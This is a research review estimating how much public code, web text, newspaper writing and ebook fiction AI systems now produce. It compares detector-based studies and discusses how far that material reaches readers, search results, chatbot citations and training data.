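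Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of coding agents in the files and commits of 128,018 GitHub projects. They estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of the projects had adopted a coding agent by February 2026, compared with 12.1% when they used files alone. These are shares of projects, and a project can count as an adopter even if people wrote nearly all of its code.

The share of commits is much lower. Khosravani and Mockus found 315,426 projects with at least one AI-attributed commit between December 2025 and April 2026. Excluding ordinary bots, agents' share of commits in these projects rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The traceable share across all public projects must have been lower, because these figures exclude projects without an AI-attributed commit.

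### Judging the code itself

A classifier that examines the code itself can find AI-written code that nobody labeled. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, built one for Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each perform a task. Their examples of human code were functions from 2018, before capable models existed, and some programming exercises from later years. For each example, one language model described in English what the function did, and a second model wrote a new function from that description. Because each AI function did the same job as its human counterpart, the classifier had to learn differences in how people and models write code.

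On functions it hadn't trained on, the classifier had an AUC of 0.96. This means it gives a randomly chosen AI function a higher score than a randomly chosen human one 96% of the time, not that 96% of its verdicts are correct. The researchers corrected their estimates for the classifier's errors with the same formula that others use for text detectors.

In a 2025 preprint, Daniotti and colleagues applied a classifier for AI-written code to 5 million GitHub functions written by 160,097 developers from 2019 to 2024. They counted a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, so the results leave out small AI edits. By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of these functions in the United States, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The study didn't cover Gitee, a site that many Chinese programmers use instead of GitHub. Developers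 who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced group.

These estimates are almost two years old and predate the release of Claude Code and most other agents in the AIDev comparison, so today's shares are probably much higher.

The choice of human examples also adds uncertainty. If programmers' habits have changed since 2018, the classifier may mistake newer human code for AI code. Exercises written to test models are a weak check on how people write ordinary software. The classifier could mistake AI code for human code if developers have reworked it.

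Daniotti and colleagues also tested the classifier on code from models released after their data ended and on code from real chatbot conversations. It still worked, but somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on the newer models' code improved the results. The tests covered only Python, which makes up about 17% of code on GitHub. A classifier trained on Python may not recognize AI code in Java or C, so these tests don't justify applying its error rates to those languages.

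### Why the shares differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). These figures are far higher than the ones above, but both can be true because the companies' figures cover only their own code.

| What the share counts | Date | Estimate |
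|---|---|---|
| New or heavily changed Python functions by US developers that AI wrote | End of 2024 | 29% |
| GitHub projects that have adopted a coding agent | February 2026 | 22% to 29% |
| Commits with an agent's trace, in projects with at least one | March 2026 | 6.7% |
| New code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies | 2026 | 75% or more |

The figures in the first two rows are similar only by coincidence, because one counts functions and the other counts projects. The third figure is low partly because the count requires a signature. The last covers mostly private code from companies that build the models and have unusually good access to them, so it can't be used as an estimate for public code.

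None of these figures measures how much of all public code AI was writing in late 2026. Traces can show that agents are spreading and give a rough minimum for how many projects use them. Estimating how much of the code AI wrote would take a current classifier tested on many programming languages.

### Does more code reach more people?

The estimates above count a commit to an abandoned hobby project the same as one to a library that thousands of programs use. They could therefore include a great deal of AI-written code that hardly anyone runs, either directly or as part of another program.

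Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many programmers who seem not to use AI may use it privately. They then added up the effects of the three generations.

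| Weekly output | Compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, which are packaged versions for others to use, rose by only 30%. The rise in lines of code is the least informative figure, since agents tend to write more lines for the same task. The 30% figure excludes any effect of autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves. The true figure would be higher if their code helped developers release more often.

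Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis for tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the 180%.

Demirer and colleagues think that human work holds back the later stages. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the project and decide when to release it. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor of A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

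[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

θ measures how much the next stage depends on the stage before it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily additional code can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The limit would rise if AI took over more of the review, so the 30% may not hold for newer tools.

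A release can also go unused, so the researchers looked at new software in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, less so on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest number of users.

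Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover good ones. The data can't separate these explanations, don't show which apps contain AI code, and leave out software that companies build for internal use. Flat downloads are good evidence that more code hasn't brought a matching increase in use, but they don't measure how many people run AI-written code. That number could have grown even though total use did not, because models may have written more of the code in popular apps.

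### Security flaws in code credited to AI

Few users read the code they run, so a flaw in AI-generated code can affect people who don't know that a model wrote it. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for files with comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They checked 7,703 of these files with CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security weakness without running the code. It found no weaknesses in 87.9% of the files. The rest had 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types, an average of four or five per file.

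Python files had weaknesses more often (16% to 19%, depending on the AI tool) than JavaScript files (about 9%) or TypeScript files (3% to 7%). CodeQL checks for fewer types of weakness in Python than in the other two, so a longer list of checks doesn't explain Python's higher rate. People may use Python for different kinds of programs, though, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

The results are a poor guide to AI code today. Schreiber and Tippe collected the files in February 2024, and over 90% of them had comments crediting ChatGPT. Developers who credit a chatbot in a comment may also differ from those who don't. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything from the comment onward as AI-generated, which could include code that a person wrote. CodeQL also checked for general quality problems that might lead to security problems later, so an attacker may not be able to exploit all 4,241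 weaknesses.

The figures also lack a comparison with similar human code, so they don't show that AI made the files less secure. Schreiber and Tippe cite two earlier experiments that compared programmers with and without AI help. In one, programmers with AI help introduced more vulnerabilities and were more confident in their work. In the other, they wrote more secure code.

More recent data on how often developers revert (undo) commits are also mixed. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, the rates were 1.4% and 1.0%. But developers can revert a commit only after noticing a problem, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years.

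Reviewers may be checking code less carefully, and so noticing less. Bodkin and colleagues found that code output in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This evidence is indirect, because reviewers can check code without commenting on it.

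## How much of the web is written by models?

Estimates of AI text on the web depend almost entirely on detectors, because web pages rarely carry anything like the agent signatures in Git commits. Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so researchers sample them from archives. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. The Internet Archive saves copies of pages and records when it first saved each one.

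Four studies from 2026 used these archives, and their main results range from 10% to 35%, mostly because they counted different things.

### Four estimates

Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran the detector open Pangram on their text. In July 2026, 10% of the pages scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Pew counted as a meaningful sign of AI authorship or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% scored that high, but only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date in their code.

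Visokay and colleagues analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 24% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. For pages entirely in English, the figure was 32.8%.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one page per site. They ran Pangram 3 on each page's longest paragraph and excluded pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English. By mid-2025, Pangram labeled about 35% of newly saved pages in the sample as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The paper calls these newly published websites, but the sample also includes new pages on old sites, so the figure is a share of new pages.

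He, Govindan, Ardi and Madhyastha used their method, DeGenTWeb, to classify 117,069 English-language sites from Common Crawl. Of the sites that first appeared in their sample in the first half of 2026, 20.9% consisted mostly of machine-generated prose.

| Study | What it counts | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | English pages of any age | Open Pangram | 10% (July 2026) |
| Pew | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% (July 2026) |
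| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% (August 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | Pangram 3 | About 35% (mid-2025) |
| He and Govindan | New English sites that are mostly machine-generated | Binoculars, combined over 15 pages | 20.9% (first half of 2026) |

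### Old pages and new ones

The 10% and 24% figures cover existing pages in a snapshot, many of them older than ChatGPT, while those from Dolezal and colleagues and from DeGenTWeb cover new material. When He and Govindan included every site in their sample, going back to 2020, the share of mostly machine-generated sites was only 7.3%.

Pew's two figures give a rough idea of how much the age of pages matters. If the detector flags 35% of pages newer than ChatGPT and 1% of older ones, about a quarter of all pages must be newer to produce an overall rate of 10%. The true share may well be higher, because new pages without a date could contain less AI text than those with one. Pew acknowledges that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

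Pew notes that its 35% is comparable to the 35% from the Internet Archive. But Pew's figure covers everything published between December 2022 and July 2026, while the Internet Archive figure covers pages that were new in mid-2025. If the AI share of new pages has kept rising, Pew's average understates the share among pages published in 2026.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the search-engine optimization firm Graphite, gives a higher estimate. It reports that about half of new articles are primarily AI-generated, and that this share has hardly changed since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the sample consisted of 55,400 English-language articles and listicles with at least 100 words. The sample left out product pages, home pages and other pages that aren't articles, so the 50% doesn't apply to new pages in general.

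Graphite's plateau is also hard to square with the trend in the stock. Suppose that a fraction r of the pages in a snapshot are new since the year before, that a share f of the new pages contain AI text, and that the share in the previous year's snapshot was s. If the old pages that remain are typical and nobody edits them, then:

yearly change in the stock's AI share = r × (f − s)

With r at 30% and f at 50%, a stock that starts at 10% gains 12 percentage points in the first year, 8.4 in the second and 5.9 in the third. A constant flow therefore makes the stock grow more slowly each year. Visokay and colleagues instead found that growth in the AI share sped up, from 4.6 points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that.

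The acceleration may have come from AI text continuing to spread on pages that aren't articles, people using models to revise old pages, or new pages replacing old ones faster. Part of it could also come from detector error. As described earlier, the data can't rule out a gradual rise in false flags after 2021, which would make the recent growth look steeper than it was.

### Why two studies of the same archive differ threefold

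Both Pew and Visokay et al. used Common Crawl and open Pangram, and their latest snapshots are a month apart. Yet one reports AI text on 10% of English pages and the other on 32.8%. The papers contain enough information to estimate the effects of some of the differences between the studies, but not all.

Pew's simple random sample of 10,000 pages has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so chance explains almost none of the gap. Visokay and colleagues oversampled the most central sites to have enough pages for comparisons, but they corrected for this by weighting by page counts. Both studies therefore estimate a share of pages, and the weights shouldn't create a large difference.

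Visokay and colleagues separate English-only pages, which make up 35.9% of their pages, from the 25.0% that combine English with another language. The AI share of these bilingual pages was 20.2%. Pew doesn't specify whether its English-language pages include bilingual pages. If they do, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is 27.6%, the weighted average of the two groups.

Pew mentions no minimum page length, but Visokay and colleagues set a minimum of 500 characters, which only 58% of captured pages meet. If none of the shorter pages contained AI text, including them would lower the 27.6% to about 16%. This is a rough calculation because the 58% covers all languages and years.

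**Error correction.** Pew published the share of pages that its detector flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. If we assume a false-positive rate of 1%, as on Pew's older pages, and a sensitivity of 72%, as for open Pangram on RAID, the correction formula raises Pew's figure from 10% to 12.7%. This result is only illustrative because the sensitivity was measured at a different cutoff.

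| Share of English pages with AI text | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues, English-only pages | 32.8% |
| With bilingual pages added | 27.6% |
| With short pages added too, if none contains AI text | 16% |
| Pew, after a rough correction for errors | 12.7% |
| Pew, as published | 10% |

These adjustments close most of the gap. Two remaining differences could explain the rest, but separating their effects would require running both procedures on the same pages.

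One difference is the cutoff. Pew chose 0.2 because it gave results close to those of a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3. Pew's procedure flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' procedure flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period, which suggests that their cutoff was looser. A looser cutoff would also catch more of the real AI text.

The two studies also analyzed different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text, but Pew used all of the body text, which can include menus and notices. A detector could miss a short AI-written passage among them. This difference could also have contributed to the different flag rates on old pages, so comparing those rates doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff.

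Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures if they skipped text extraction. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. Their adjustment accounts for much of the gap between the two estimates but leaves 3 to 9 percentage points unexplained.

Pew also compared its results with those of Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two detectors agreed on 96%. Because most pages are human-written, two unrelated detectors with similar flag rates would have agreed on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two detectors flagged similar percentages of pages overall, which makes the trend more credible. But they come from the same company, so the comparison can't reveal AI text that both miss.

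### Judging a site from 15 pages

DeGenTWeb avoids verdicts on single pages. To classify a site, He and Govindan follow four steps:

1. They discard pages with fewer than 200 tokens of English main text, pages that consist largely of lists or repeated lines, and pages that share more than half of their text with others on the site.
2. They run Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages.
3. They summarize the 15 scores with nine numbers, the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile. These describe the whole spread of scores, so one odd page has little influence.
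4. A simple classifier turns the nine numbers into a verdict.

The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites archived in 2014 and 1,172 copies of such sites whose main text they had replaced with model-written text. In nine of ten test runs, the classifier wrongly labeled at most 0.12% of the human-written sites as machine-generated. The researchers also had models polish the text of another 328 sites, and the classifier labeled at most three of these as machine-generated in any run.

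Combining a detector's results across a site's pages works because its mistakes tend to cancel out. With a single cutoff, Binoculars flagged 87% of the pages on the machine-generated sites. If its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 15 pages would miss only about one such site in 4,500. The actual miss rate was 1.5%, or about one in 67. The mistakes evidently cluster, probably because pages on one site tend to share a model, a subject and a layout. Even so, voting reduced the miss rate from 13% for single pages to 1.5% for sites.

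The filters in the first step matter about as much. When the researchers used any English page, the classifier missed 13.7% of the machine-generated sites and mislabeled 1.7% of the human-written ones.

This accuracy comes with limited coverage. He and Govindan started with about 1.3 million sites, and only 9% had 15 suitable pages. The 20.9% figure therefore applies to sites with a good deal of English prose, not to a restaurant's five-page site or an online shop with one-line product descriptions.

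It is also a minimum. The share of mostly machine-generated sites peaked at 25.0% among those that first appeared in the first half of 2025, then fell. He and Govindan suspect that it fell because DeGenTWeb misses sites made with newer models, and their tests support this. In September 2026, they made 67 sites with the latest version of Wix's AI website builder, and DeGenTWeb detected none of them. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate for early 2026 also rests on only 2,839 sites, so it is weak evidence that AI sites have become less common.

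DeGenTWeb also doesn't count sites that switched to AI-generated text partway through if too many of their sampled pages predate the switch. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 4,774 (14%) had newer pages that scored clearly more like machine text than the older ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only 334 sites on average showed such a change.

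### What the archives leave out

None of these figures covers everything people read online. Common Crawl saves only pages that its crawler can reach, so it misses content in apps, behind logins and on sites that block crawlers. This excludes much of social media, including many public posts. Pew says that paywalled sites are probably underrepresented too. The crawler also doesn't run scripts, so a page that uses one to build its text may be saved nearly empty.

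Single comments and product reviews are also missing because they are too short for detectors. The detector gives a page of a hundred comments a single score. Visokay and colleagues conclude that their estimates do not measure AI text on social platforms.

The Internet Archive can first save a page long after it was published, so some of the "new" pages are old. Counting these as new would lower the estimated AI share. Dolezal and colleagues also excluded pages deep within a site's folders. They included at most one page per site, which gives a hobby blog the same weight as a large news site. If a few sites publish thousands of AI pages each, the AI share of all new pages could be much higher than 35%.

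The direction of the overall bias is unknown. Leaving out paywalled newspapers may raise the measured AI share, since large American newspapers have little detectable AI text. Private and social writing could contain more or less AI text than public pages.

### Differences by language and type of site

Visokay and colleagues estimated an AI share of 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without any English in August 2026. The gap was under one percentage point in February 2023. English-only pages had the higher share in every version of the statistical model that allowed the AI share to change over time. The size of the gap is less certain, because the 17.0% depends heavily on the assumptions about sensitivity described earlier. That figure is also an average over many languages, so it isn't an estimate for any one of them.

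Both page-level studies found the most AI text on .com sites.

| Type of domain | Pew, English pages (2026) | Visokay and colleagues, all languages (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The levels differ for the reasons already given, but the order is the same, and .com has about twice the share of .org in both studies. Pew's figures for the last two rows are based on little evidence. Its 2026 samples included 669 .gov pages, and 0.8% of them is five pages, some of which may be false alarms. The larger study gives better evidence that universities and governments publish some AI text. It also shows that language, page length and link centrality explain only part of the gap between .com and .gov. Giving both groups of pages the same mix of these features narrowed the gap from 23.6 percentage points to 18.9,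 although there were few .gov pages to compare for parts of that mix.

Money may be one reason why .com leads. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or a paid service, on 80% of mostly machine-generated sites and 60% of the others. Many belonged to businesses such as plumbers and clinics. Personal and organizational sites were rarely machine-generated.

Longer pages also had more AI text (30.2%) than pages with fewer than 150 words (15.2%). But Visokay and colleagues assumed that their detectors are equally sensitive at all lengths. If the detectors miss more AI text on short pages, the real difference is smaller.

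### AI text in American newspapers

Newspapers are a useful comparison because editors are supposed to check what they publish. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector Pangram labeled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI text, for a total of about 9%. False alarms can explain very little of this, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022 in a separate collection.

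The 9% is roughly a quarter of the share that Dolezal and colleagues found among new web pages at about the same time, also with a version of Pangram. The average hides large differences between newspapers:

- At papers with a circulation above 100,000, Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles. At smaller papers, it flagged 9.3%.
- Weather reports had the highest average AI score of any topic, and stories about war and crime were among the lowest.
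- At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles. Guest writers accounted for most of the flagged authors, while regular columnists had almost no flagged work.

The sample includes only newspapers with a working RSS feed (a machine-readable list of new articles), so it may not represent papers with fewer technical resources. The researchers could match only about half of the articles to circulation data.

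In US newspapers, unlike on the wider web, Pangram flagged a larger share of articles in other languages (31.0%, mostly Spanish) than in English (8.0%). This may be because local papers use models to translate their English stories, though translation by itself doesn't seem to trigger the detector. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages, the average AI score fell. The newspaper result doesn't conflict with the one for the wider web, because Spanish-language newspapers in the United States are a tiny and unusual part of the world's non-English pages.

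Readers seldom learn that a newspaper article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that AI use had been disclosed for only seven. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. Counting disclosures, as studies of code do when they count agent signatures, would therefore have found fewer than one in 25 of these articles.

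## Who reads the material after it is published?

Outside researchers rarely have data on how many people open a page, so they use links, search results and sales to estimate who encounters AI text.

### Links as a stand-in for readers

Visokay and colleagues sorted web domains into six tiers by PageRank, a link-based score. They estimate that in August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the most central tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central. The top tier consists mostly of platforms and large institutions, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The bottom tier includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

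The AI share rises at every step from the most central tier to the least central, and differences in language, page length and domain type explain almost none of the gap. The two least central tiers hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

Correcting for detector errors is especially important in this comparison. On English-only pages from before 2022, open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of those in the top tier and 2.7% of those in the bottom tier. A raw count of flags would have made the central sites look more like the others than they are.

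To estimate exposure, one can weight each tier by its share of PageRank instead of its share of pages:

exposure-weighted share = sum over tiers of (share of PageRank × AI share)

Visokay and colleagues define an exposure-weighted measure of this kind but report only the share of pages, though their figures allow a rough estimate. The top tier has 30.2% of the PageRank and an AI share of 11.6%, the next tier has 10.1% and 13.2%, and the bottom tier has 21.3% and 27.5%. The other three tiers have 38.4% of the PageRank, and their AI shares must lie between 13.2% and 27.5%. The exposure-weighted share is therefore between 16% and 21%, below the 24% for pages. The estimate is rough because the PageRank shares are averages over snapshots since 2019.

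Link weight is still a poor measure of readership. If a blog's footer links to WordPress.org, that link raises WordPress.org's score even if no visitor clicks it. Every page also gets the score of its domain, so a rarely visited page on Yahoo counts as much as Yahoo's home page.

### AI text in search results

Search results are closer to what people see. He and Govindan entered the titles of 10,000 random wikiHow articles as Bing queries between February and August 2025 and collected the top 20 results for each. These results came from 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough suitable prose for DeGenTWeb to classify. It labeled 13.6% of those as mostly machine-generated. At least one such site appeared in the top 10 results for 43.8% of queries and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

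Machine-generated sites make up a smaller share of search results than the 63.5% might suggest. The 2,470 machine-generated sites appeared about 6.1 times each, which makes roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or 1.5 in every 20. The true number is probably higher, because DeGenTWeb couldn't classify most of the sites and misses text from newer models. If the 15,000 results were spread randomly across queries, about 79% of queries would have had at least one, rather than 63.5%, so they must be concentrated on certain subjects.

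Bing ranked machine-generated sites only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. Searchers could have opened these sites, but the study has no data on clicks, so it doesn't show whether they read them.

Many of these sites have old addresses. The Internet Archive had saved pages from 1,669 of the 2,470 before 2023, and about a third of those had been unused or dormant. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 but later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites may still link to an old address, which could help its new owner attract visitors.

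The machine-generated sites don't seem to depend on regular readers. Only 3.1% of them had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of the other sites, and He and Govindan conclude that they tend to earn money from one-off visits. One group of 18 sites that shared an advertising account had over 290,000 posts, so even a few visits per post would give it a large total audience.

### Books that people buy

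Sales are better evidence of demand than links or search positions. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all of them self-published genre fiction. They ran Pangram on the full texts and matched the results to daily Amazon sales. A book counts as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its passages.

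| | No AI text | Light AI text | Substantial AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of books | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Share of copies sold | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of revenue | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Share of the best-selling 5% | 73% | 17% | 10% |

Through about the first 90 days after release, including preorders, the average book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as the average book with none. Counting titles therefore overstates the reach of AI text in this market.

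However, many people buy books that contain substantial AI text. These books accounted for almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000. None of the books in the sample disclosed whether they contained AI text, so buyers may not have known which ones did.

The sample leaves out books that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, and those books sold almost nothing. If AI models wrote many of them, the gap between the AI share of titles and the AI share of sales is even wider than the table shows.

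Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked whether AI books reduce sales of other books. By early 2026, the number of books that sold in a quarter was 19.2 times its level in early 2023, while revenue was only 8.9 times as high. These multiples exaggerate the growth of the market, because the data include only books released since January 2023. The number of books in the data would have grown 13-fold even if the rate of new releases had stayed constant.

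Comparing books over the same period after release avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book without AI text fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI text appeared last in that genre and was least common there. This pattern would be expected if AI books took readers from other authors, but the genres can differ in many other ways. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associational.

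### How far do influence campaigns spread?

Influence campaigns aim to change opinions, so investigators want to know whether the campaigns' content reaches new audiences. In a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed the Breakout Scale, which grades campaigns by how far they spread.

| Category | How far the campaign spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
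| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading to new communities |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, with mainstream news outlets repeating its content |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence |

OpenAI used the scale in its first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024. OpenAI described five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, all of which had used its models, and put none of them above Category 2. In August 2024, it placed an Iranian campaign that had generated articles and posts about the US presidential election at the low end of Category 2.

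Investigators can often grade a campaign on the scale from public evidence, without a platform's private data. But the category doesn't measure audience size. A tweet with 150,000 views, like the most-viewed one in the Rybar case, could belong to a Category 1 or 2 campaign if the campaign's content never left X. An article with few readers could put a campaign in Category 4 if a mainstream newspaper repeated the article's claims.

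OpenAI's low grades show that generating content with ChatGPT didn't guarantee an audience, but without a comparison with similar campaigns that didn't use ChatGPT, it's unclear whether it helped. The grades also cover only campaigns that OpenAI caught, and successful ones may be better at avoiding detection. The grades aren't independent, since OpenAI was assessing misuse of its own product and Nimmo had joined its investigations team. They are over two years old, so they are weak evidence about campaigns that use current models.

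### Chatbots that cite AI text

Some readers of AI text are other AI systems. When a chatbot searches the web, it can repeat a claim from a page to someone who never opens that page, so the page's visitor statistics understate how many people its content reaches.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 English-language queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The chatbots cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers retrieved text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated.

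The reported share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The exact figures are less reliable than the finding that Copilot had the highest share. ChatGPT's 7.3% is a share of all the sources it cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't retrieve. If they retrieved ChatGPT's sources at the same rate as the whole set, the share among its retrieved sources would be about 10%. The results by topic are also inconsistent. Allaham and Diakopoulos write that environmental queries had the highest AI share, but in their own counts health queries had the highest, at 16.3% against 13.3% for environmental queries.

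The overall 16% may be too low. In a test on 105 articles from sites that journalists and other experts had identified as AI-generated, Pangram missed 31%. At that miss rate, the true share would be about 23%. The actual miss rate may be lower, because people may have written some of those articles, and Pangram caught all 200 texts that the researchers generated with AI.

Most of the AI-generated sources were on rarely cited sites. The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. As with links, AI text is more common on less prominent sites.

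The audit records which sources chatbots cite but doesn't measure how many people read the answers. A source cited once in the audit might be used in a single conversation or, if the question is common, in millions of them.

### When models train on model text

Developers also use web pages to train new models, and ordinary quality filters don't keep AI text out. To select pages, He and Govindan used the quality filter that Dolma's developers built for choosing training data. Each site they identified as machine-generated had 15 pages that passed the filter.

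Training on AI-generated text could cause model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model trained only on its output. Rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear first, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

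In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one, and performance declined over the generations. The decline was only minor when they kept 10% of the original human text in the training data.

The outcome depends heavily on whether model text replaces human text or joins it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) calculated the difference for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If E is the error of a model trained on the original data, the error of the nth model in the sequence is:

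- E × n, if each generation's output replaces the earlier data
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if the output joins the earlier data

The tenth model has 10 times the original error with replacement but only 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, no matter how many generations follow. The researchers found a similar contrast in experiments with small language models.

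Real training is closer to adding model text to human text than to replacing it, because developers can still use pages from before ChatGPT. But the added text can still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that in a similarly simple setting, even a small fixed share of model text can stop a model from improving as its training data grow.

Developers can also select their training data instead of using whatever is on the web. Dolezal and colleagues expect little effect on the later stages of training, which mostly use newly generated data or tasks in simulated environments. They consider it an open question whether collapse also occurs when the text comes from many different models instead of a single series in which each model is trained on the previous one's output.

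There is little direct evidence on whether model collapse affects released models. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes model collapse as observed in practice, but cites laboratory experiments. *Dream machine* (2026) calls the published evidence on recent releases mixed. The AI share of the web isn't enough to determine whether released models are affected, because the effect depends on how much human text developers keep and how they weight it.

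### Has AI text changed the web?

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about how AI text is changing the web. They calculated a monthly AI score for their sample of newly archived pages and checked whether other properties of the pages changed along with it.

| Expected change as AI text increases | What they measured | Correlation with the AI score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
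| Pages become more alike in content | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Tone becomes more positive | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | Yes |
| More claims are false | Share of checked claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Writing styles become more alike | Three-character sequences that pairs of pages share | 0.24 | No |
| Pages link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
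| Text becomes more repetitive | How much a file shrinks when compressed | −0.02 | No |

A correlation between two monthly trends is weak evidence that one caused the other, because many things changed on the web after 2022. Comparing the pages directly gives better evidence. Pages with AI text were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, though both groups were very diverse (0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means the same content). The AI pages' average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high, at 0.70 against 0.34.

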